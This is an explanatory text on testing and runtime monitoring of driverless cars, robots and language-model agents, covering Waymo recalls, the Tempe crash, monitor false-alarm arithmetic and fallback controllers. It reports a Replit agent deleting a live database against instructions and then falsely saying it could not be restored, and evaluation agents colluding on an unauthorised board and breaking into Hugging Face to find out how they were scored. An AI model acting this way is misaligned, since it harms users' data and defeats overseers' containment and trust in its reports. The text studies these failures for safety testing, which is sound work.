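The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the November update but doesn't explain how Waymo validated it, and it doesn't mention any simulated tests before the August release. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested a description of every test and simulation related to the problem, with the criteria and results. The letter contains only questions, so it doesn't show whether Waymo had simulated a stopped school bus with the new software.

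A suitable test would not have required an unusual scene. Both the bus and the car can stand still for most of it. But the test would have to continue after the car had stopped, because the fault appeared while the car was waiting. It would also have to use the complete software, including the new predictions and the older features. A suitable specification would be:

*Once the car has stopped for a school bus, its speed stays at zero until the red lights are off and the stop arm is back in.*

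A test would have missed the fault if it ended with a pass as soon as the car stopped, or if it counted only collisions, since there were none. If Waymo ran a longer test and the fault did not appear, its simulated buses or other traffic may have lacked some detail that triggered the new predictions on real streets. Engineers would then have to repair the simulator, which would be much harder than adding a missing scenario or specification.

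### The death in Tempe

Investigators are still looking for some of the causes in the school-bus case, but the investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is complete. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

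The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At the car's speed of about 43 mph, hard braking would have stopped it in roughly three seconds. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to recognise that she was crossing. The software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

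The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The human operator, whose job was to take over in such situations, had been looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that the two systems would not interfere.

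Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with that braking switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 runs and slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. The simulation tested only a substitute for the missing braking, not Uber's own software.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency, which develops when people monitor a machine that usually works. It listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and weak state oversight as further contributing factors. The lesson for testing, unlike that of the school buses, concerns human monitoring. Uber relied on a person to catch what the software missed, but people are bad at watching for rare events, and Uber had not made sure that this person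 was watching.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 included one because its cars could enter flooded roads and one because they could enter closed freeway lanes. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that the second recall covered nearly 4,000 cars, after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

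A specification about keeping a safe distance from people and vehicles would not catch either fault. A car can drive into deep water on an empty road. On a closed ramp, it can stay in its lane and within the speed limit while heading for workers or a missing road surface. Testers need separate rules about where the car may drive, and a simulator that represents water and temporary closures well enough for the car to recognise them.

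These recalls document faults that Waymo's main safety statistics, its crash comparison, might not reflect. An empty car stuck in water may injure nobody, and the comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has not driven enough miles on them.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents have no equivalent of a crash rate per mile, but their developers can observe how people use them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let Claude Code work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

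This suggests that people stop checking every step as they gain experience, but still watch and step in when something looks wrong. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed, since the user may have changed their mind, and the study does not give an accident rate. Only 0.8% of actions in a sample of tool calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but at that rate a million actions would include 8,000 of them. These figures are approximate because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions.

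One accident is well documented because the user described it publicly as it happened. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

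The deletion was surprising, but the damage also depended on the ordinary design decision to give the agent access to live data. A written instruction not to change anything is only another input to a language model. A database that rejects the agent's commands protects the data whatever the agent does. Testers should also check what an agent tells the user after a mistake, because a false report can stop someone from repairing the damage in time.

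Tests of such agents can cause accidents too. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

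Failures in a test are harmless only if the test environment is sealed, and the agents in this evaluation reached a real company's systems. A capable agent may treat containment as an obstacle to get around, so testers have to check the containment separately and monitor the agents during the test. When agents share information, their runs are not independent, because one agent's discovery can change the behaviour of hundreds of others.

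### Rates and unnoticed failures

Case reports do not give rates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that incident counts can mislead because a company that drives more miles or in more difficult places has more opportunities for an incident. Waymo publishes its mileage, which solves part of this problem for crashes, but other driverless-taxi companies do not publish theirs. For incidents involving school buses, the right measure is how often a car meets a stopped bus rather than mileage, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle.

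Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and Waymo's safety board considered data on human violations before it decided on the recall. But nobody can fairly compare Waymo's vehicles with human drivers without knowing the share of encounters that end in a violation for each group. The Replit accident has the same problem, because there is no public count of how many times such agents have worked on a live database without damaging it.

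Records also leave out failures that nobody noticed. The bus in Austin had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. In a district without such cameras, the same incident might have gone unrecorded unless the bus driver reported it or Waymo found it in its own data.

If two groups look for incidents independently, investigators can estimate how many both have missed. Suppose a company finds 30 incidents, schools find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The company has then found 12 of the schools' 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is

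30 / 0.6 = 50

The two lists together contain 38 different incidents, so about 12 are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, because incidents that are easy to notice are more likely to appear on both lists, and this overlap makes each search look more thorough than it is.

The descriptions in the records can also be incomplete. Companies write the crash narratives they submit to the regulator. Jang had a language model read these narratives and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how operators frame their accounts. Structured fields, such as the point of contact or whether an airbag deployed, are therefore more reliable than the narratives.

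For language-model agents, there is often no second list of failures to compare with the first. A customer who receives a plausible but incorrect answer may never find out, and an agent that leaves a row out of a spreadsheet causes no noise or visible damage.

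## Trials of checks that run while the agent is working

A program that compares an agent's behaviour with a rule at every step can detect, and sometimes prevent, failures that no customer or bus driver would report. Testers can run such checks on the finished machine before release, on a new version that does not yet control anything, or during normal use. The checks' value depends on how many alarms are false and what happens after an alarm.

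### Tests that react to the system

In online testing, a program computes each input during the run from the system's latest reaction, and compares every reaction with a model of correct behaviour. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes this for autonomous vehicles, using the controller of a driverless freight train as its example. Every tenth of a second, the controller sends the engine a command to brake, coast or accelerate. The command depends on the train's position and speed, how far the train is allowed to travel, and whether a sensor detects an obstacle.

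Suppose a tester wants to check that a train waiting at the end of its permitted stretch sets off when it receives permission to go further. With a fixed script, the permission might arrive while the train is still rolling, because braking took longer than the script assumed. An online test sends it only after the train has stopped. Eder and colleagues propose running many such tests at once, some in simulation and some on a real train. A coordinating program would track which transitions in the model still lacked a test and assign them to test agents.

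Only the tests of the controller's software come with a guarantee. They are complete, which means that every correct program passes all of them and every faulty program fails at least one. The researchers' model of the controller has six states. Its inputs can take infinitely many values, but they affect the controller only through conditions such as whether the train is above the speed limit, so the researchers group them into 28 classes. About 600 tests are then enough for completeness, each with at most four steps: up to two to reach a state, one to apply an input, and one to identify the resulting state.

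"Correct" here means that the program behaves like the model, so the tests cannot expose a mistake in the model itself. The guarantee also assumes that the program has no extra states and uses the same conditions as the model. If the train should slow to 8 m/s when its position readings are poor, but a programmer typed 9, a test at 15 m/s would still pass. Engineers have to rule out such differences by analysing the source code.

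Eder and colleagues exclude neural networks, which have no list of conditions to compare. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial of the whole method. Testers can still choose inputs for a learned agent while it runs and check its reactions, but they cannot call the tests complete.

### Rules that a monitor checks at every step

A runtime monitor can use the same kind of specification as a simulated test. In temporal logic, with v for speed, the earlier rule for a car that has stopped for a school bus becomes

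always (if stopped for a school bus, then (v = 0 until (lights off and arm in)))

The monitor only has to remember whether the car is still waiting. An invented run might look like this:

| Step | Red lights | Stop arm | Car's speed (m/s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flashing | out | 0 | open |
| 2 | flashing | out | 0 | open |
| 3 | off | out | 0 | open |
| 4 | off | out | 1 | violated |

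If the arm had been in at step 4, the car would have been free to go. If the arm never goes back in, the verdict stays open, and a car that keeps waiting breaks no rule.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026) point out in *AgentLTL* that while an agent is still working, a monitor cannot detect a violation of a rule that something must eventually happen, because it may still happen. They check such rules after the run. If the rule has a deadline, such as "within 30 seconds", the monitor can detect a violation once the deadline passes.

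The verdict at step 4 comes too late, because the car has already moved. A monitor can prevent the violation by checking each command before the car carries it out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) does this for customer-service agents. When the agent proposes a tool call, the checker adds the call to the record and tests whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the agent has to propose something else. The table shows results on τ-bench.

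| Agent | Tasks | Followed the policy, without checks | Solved within the policy, without checks | Solved within the policy, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With checks, both agents followed the policy in every run because the checker is designed to let through only calls that satisfy the formulas. The checker would not enforce a clause that engineers left out or translated wrongly. The last two columns are more informative, since they show that the checks did not interfere with useful work.

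How a check responds to a violation also matters. Elkoussy and Perez tried two responses on seven models. Blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent insisted, improved rule-following in five models. Ending the run after the agent broke the same rule three times was the worst setting for four models, because the agent had no chance to recover.

A language model can do the checking instead, which avoids the need to write formulas but adds a new source of mistakes. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents based on two GPT-4.1 models on τ²-Bench and counted how often they changed the database when they should have refused. Without checks, this happened in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%), nearly all of them about flights. Adding a checking model, a chance to correct rejected actions and a safe stop made no significant difference.

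Im traced two conversations in which the checking model had rejected valid requests. In one, it rejected an order change five times, four times because it found no confirmation that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a message, but the software had cut the message off at character 800. Developers therefore need to test these checks as well as the agent.

Temporal-logic rules also depend on good records. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a temporal-logic monitor. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. When approvals are missing from the records, a rule like "no payment without prior approval" raises an alarm for every payment. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the generic rules in the Kekatos study raised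 alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs.

### Monitors that learn what normal operation looks like

Nobody can write a rule for every failure, so some monitors learn from recorded runs and flag whatever differs from them. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine two signals. To detect unfamiliar camera images, they train one neural network on images from successful runs to reproduce the output of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The two outputs differ on unfamiliar images. For the other signal, the robot's policy generates many candidate movements for the same image. If these fall into clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, there is no problem. If they scatter without a pattern, the robot may be about to fail.

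The monitor raises an alarm only when both signals are high over a short period. In five tasks, two of them with real robots, it flagged 91% of failed runs but also 35% of successful ones. With the same thresholds, an alarm on either signal alone would have flagged every failure and 95% of the successes.

MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, monitors a drone's heading commands with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on commands given far from any obstacle. When the navigation software switches back and forth between directions, the autoencoder reconstructs the commands poorly and the monitor raises an alarm. In the flights where the monitor correctly predicted danger, the first alarm came an average of 42 to 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre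 of an obstacle. The monitor gave no warning in some unsafe flights because the drone flew steadily, though too close to an obstacle.

Two other monitors use more of the agent's internal data. *EvoEye* (2026) predicts whether a simulated car will crash within three seconds, based on what the car's software detects, predicts, plans and commands. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) breaks a policy's internal activity into nameable features. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, the alarm can indicate that the gripper is closing too early.

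| Monitor | Trial | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | Five robot tasks | 91% of failed runs | 35% of successful runs |
| MazraehKhatiri | 189 simulated drone flights | 52% of unsafe flights | 10% of safe flights |
| MazraehKhatiri | 542 simulated drone flights | 87% of unsafe flights | 10% of safe flights |
| *EvoEye* | Simulated highway, cars cutting in | 18% of dangerous moments | about 1% of safe moments |
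| *EvoEye* | Simulated junction | 54% of dangerous moments | about 1% of safe moments |

Ahmed and colleagues found that their named features detected failures about as well as the policy's full internal activity. With one policy, the chance that a failure got a higher risk score than a success was 0.991 using the features and 0.988 using the full activity, and the features caused half as many false alarms. But using internal activity isn't always an advantage. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared two ways of predicting when a driving model would plan a poor path. The method that used the model's internal activity scored 0.868 on the same measure, while the one that used only the car's state, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.924.

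A monitor can also score well just by flagging runs that last a long time. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced the monitor of Römer and colleagues with a clock that has no sensors and raises an alarm when a run has lasted unusually long. The clock matched or beat the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs not flagged) in four of the five tasks. In one, the clock scored 0.97 and the monitor 0.71. Successful runs end as soon as the robot finishes, while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a late alarm is almost always correct but almost always comes too late to be useful.

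When the score gave more credit for early alarms, the clock was never significantly better than the monitor and was clearly worse in two tasks. Among runs still going after a quarter of the maximum time, the monitor's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 (guessing gives 0.5) in the four tasks with enough data. These monitors therefore give some early warning, but much less than their overall scores suggest.

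### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal steps, and one step in 10,000 is a failure. A million steps then contain 100 failures and 999,900 normal steps, and the monitor raises

95 true alarms + 9,999 false alarms = 10,094 alarms

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are true. At ten steps per second, a false alarm would sound about every ten seconds, and a human supervisor would soon ignore the alarms.

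The drone trials show the same effect on a smaller scale. The false-alarm rate was 10% in both sets of flights, but 74% of alarms were correct in the first set and 43% in the second. The monitor detected fewer failures in the second set, and those flights were also about half as likely to be unsafe. Test sets usually contain far more failures than ordinary service does, so a larger share of alarms will be correct in a test than in service.

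A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts at most one false alarm per successful run, however many steps raised one. If every step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful runs with 100 steps would contain at least one.

In the example, each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a failure by 95, because an alarm is 95 times as likely during a failure (95%) as during a normal step (1%).

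| Independent alarms | Odds of a failure | Share of such alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 to 105 | 0.94% |
| 2 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| 3 | 86 to 1 | 99% |

Three alarms in a row from one monitor are rarely independent. A reflection that triggers a false alarm will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring at the next step, a million steps contain about 2,500 false triple alarms, and only about 3% of triple alarms are true. Alarms from two monitors with different sensors or methods are better evidence than repeated alarms from one.

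Waiting for more evidence also takes time and can cause a monitor to miss failures. At a looser setting, the monitor in *EvoEye* detected 81% of highway crashes when a single warning was enough and 35% when it needed ten in a row. In one simulated encounter from *AutoAgent0* (2026), a monitor needed three consecutive warnings before it could intervene. It got fewer than three, and the car hit a pedestrian.

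A cheap response reduces the need to wait. Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if

chance that the alarm is true × harm prevented > cost of the response

If only 0.94% of alarms are correct, responding to them is worthwhile only when the harm is at least 106 times as bad as the response. A collision with a pedestrian is far worse than 106 brief slowdowns, so a car could ease off at the first alarm and brake hard only when a second monitor agrees. If the car needs 12 m to stop from 9 m/s, slowing to 7 m/s shortens the stopping distance to about 7 m with the same braking. But at a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the car would ease off every ten seconds and hardly be usable, so even this mild response requires a lower rate.

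### When a simple controller takes over

Sifakis and Harel's trusted fallback, described earlier, follows the Simplex architecture. The fallback is a simple controller that might do no more than brake in a straight line, so engineers can verify it. It has to take over from the complex controller while braking can still keep the car safe.

For a car at 9 m/s that needs 12 m to stop, switching at 12 m is too late, because the car may travel another 0.9 m before the next check. The complex controller may drive on only if

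distance to the obstacle > stopping distance + speed × time between checks

The limit is 12.9 m with ten checks per second and 21 m with one. A slow monitor increases it in the same way. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability of a future rule violation, and each check takes about 0.1 seconds in driving, which adds another 0.9 m to the limit.

The proof covers the simple controller and the assumed braking distance, but not the sensors. If both controllers rely on a camera that misses a pedestrian, switching between them will not help. The simple controller must also be able to override the normal plan. In another simulated encounter in *AutoAgent0*, animals on the road triggered a braking proposal from a safety rule, but it had to compete with the normal plan, which had a higher score. The car braked later and still hit the animals.

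A fallback that checks only for collisions can miss other violations. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts where a command will take the car and rejects the command if the car would enter a restricted zone, even if the zone has no obstacles. Cars need this check to avoid closed freeway ramps and flooded roads.

Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that drives on, and hard braking on a fast road can cause a collision from behind. If the table-building robot freezes with its hand closed, it may trap a finger, but if it opens its hand, it may drop the table leg. A customer-service agent that stops halfway through an exchange may have cancelled the old order without placing the new one. Each situation needs its own fallback, and testers have to trigger each one at many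 moments in a run to find out when it makes things worse.

### Trying out a new version on real traffic

In shadow running, a new version of the agent receives the same live inputs as the current one, but its outputs go only into a log, so nobody gets hurt if it misbehaves. Engineers can see how often the two versions disagree, whether the new one crashes or responds too slowly, and how it handles inputs that no simulator contained.

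The log doesn't record how people would have responded to the new version's actions, because it never took them. As in open-loop replay, every input results from the current version's driving, so if the new version would have slowed down near a kerb, nobody learns whether a pedestrian would then have stepped out. If the two versions have a 99% chance of agreeing on each step, independently of the other steps, they agree throughout a 100-step run only 37% of the time. In a conversation, the new version can draft a reply to each message, but the customer answers the current version's reply.

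Shadow running suits monitors better than drivers because a monitor without control can still record its alarms over millions of ordinary steps. This gives a realistic false-alarm rate, but the recorded alarms don't show whether acting on them would have prevented harm.

In a staged release, the new version takes control of a small share of vehicles or conversations, and the developer increases that share if nothing goes wrong. This shows how people respond to the new version, but it also exposes some of them to new faults. Assigning the old and new versions at random makes the comparison fair, because both operate on the same streets or with the same kinds of customer.

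Releasing software to a small part of a fleet first gives little information about rare faults. In autumn 2025, Waymo received one school-bus citation per 1.2 million miles. A release to 1% of its fleet would have covered 20,000 miles a week, so the first citation would have taken about 60 weeks on average. A monitor that checked whether the car followed the school-bus rule at every stopped bus could have detected violations much sooner, since many violations never lead to a citation.

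Small stages can also miss changes in behaviour that depend on scale. In the crossing game described earlier, stepping out becomes worthwhile only when more than half of the cars are driverless. A trial in which 1% of cars are driverless would not reveal this.

### From field failures to new simulated tests

After a failure in service, engineers can rebuild the situation in a simulator and check that the old software fails there too. If it doesn't, the simulation is missing something that contributed to the failure. Once it does, they vary the details, run the repaired software on all the variants, and repeat these tests for every later version. They test variants because a repair may work only for the exact case that prompted it, as happened with the Go programs.

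MazraehKhatiri automated part of this for drones. A search program places obstacles in a simulator until the simulated flight matches a recorded one, then moves them to make the flight harder. ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, adapted the method and tried it for six months. The trial exposed flaws that manual tests had missed, and the company made the method a required check before each release. One engineer reported that some of the generated tests resembled problems the robots later had in the real world. However, engineers had written the starting scenarios by hand, and automatic conversion of field failures into tests was only planned.

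Retraining a monitor on new scenarios near its mistakes can improve it within a simulator. In *EvoEye*, a program searched for such scenarios and retrained the monitor on them. On test scenarios the monitor had not trained on, the share of dangerous moments it detected at the 1% setting rose from 18% to 22% on the highway and from 54% to 56% at the junction.

There is little evidence that feedback lowers failure rates in service. The ANYbotics trial measured flaws found and engineers' opinions, and the *EvoEye* trial measured simulated crashes. Waymo turns events from its fleet into training data and simulated tests, but its cars kept passing school buses after the update.

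Simply comparing incident counts before and after a repair can also mislead. Suppose a fleet has 20 incidents of one kind in the ten weeks before engineers add new tests, and 12 in the ten weeks afterwards. If the tests made no difference and each of the 32 incidents was equally likely to fall in either period, the second period would contain 12 or fewer about 11% of the time. Developers could get stronger evidence by counting failures per encounter over a longer period, and by releasing the repaired version to a random half of the fleet first.
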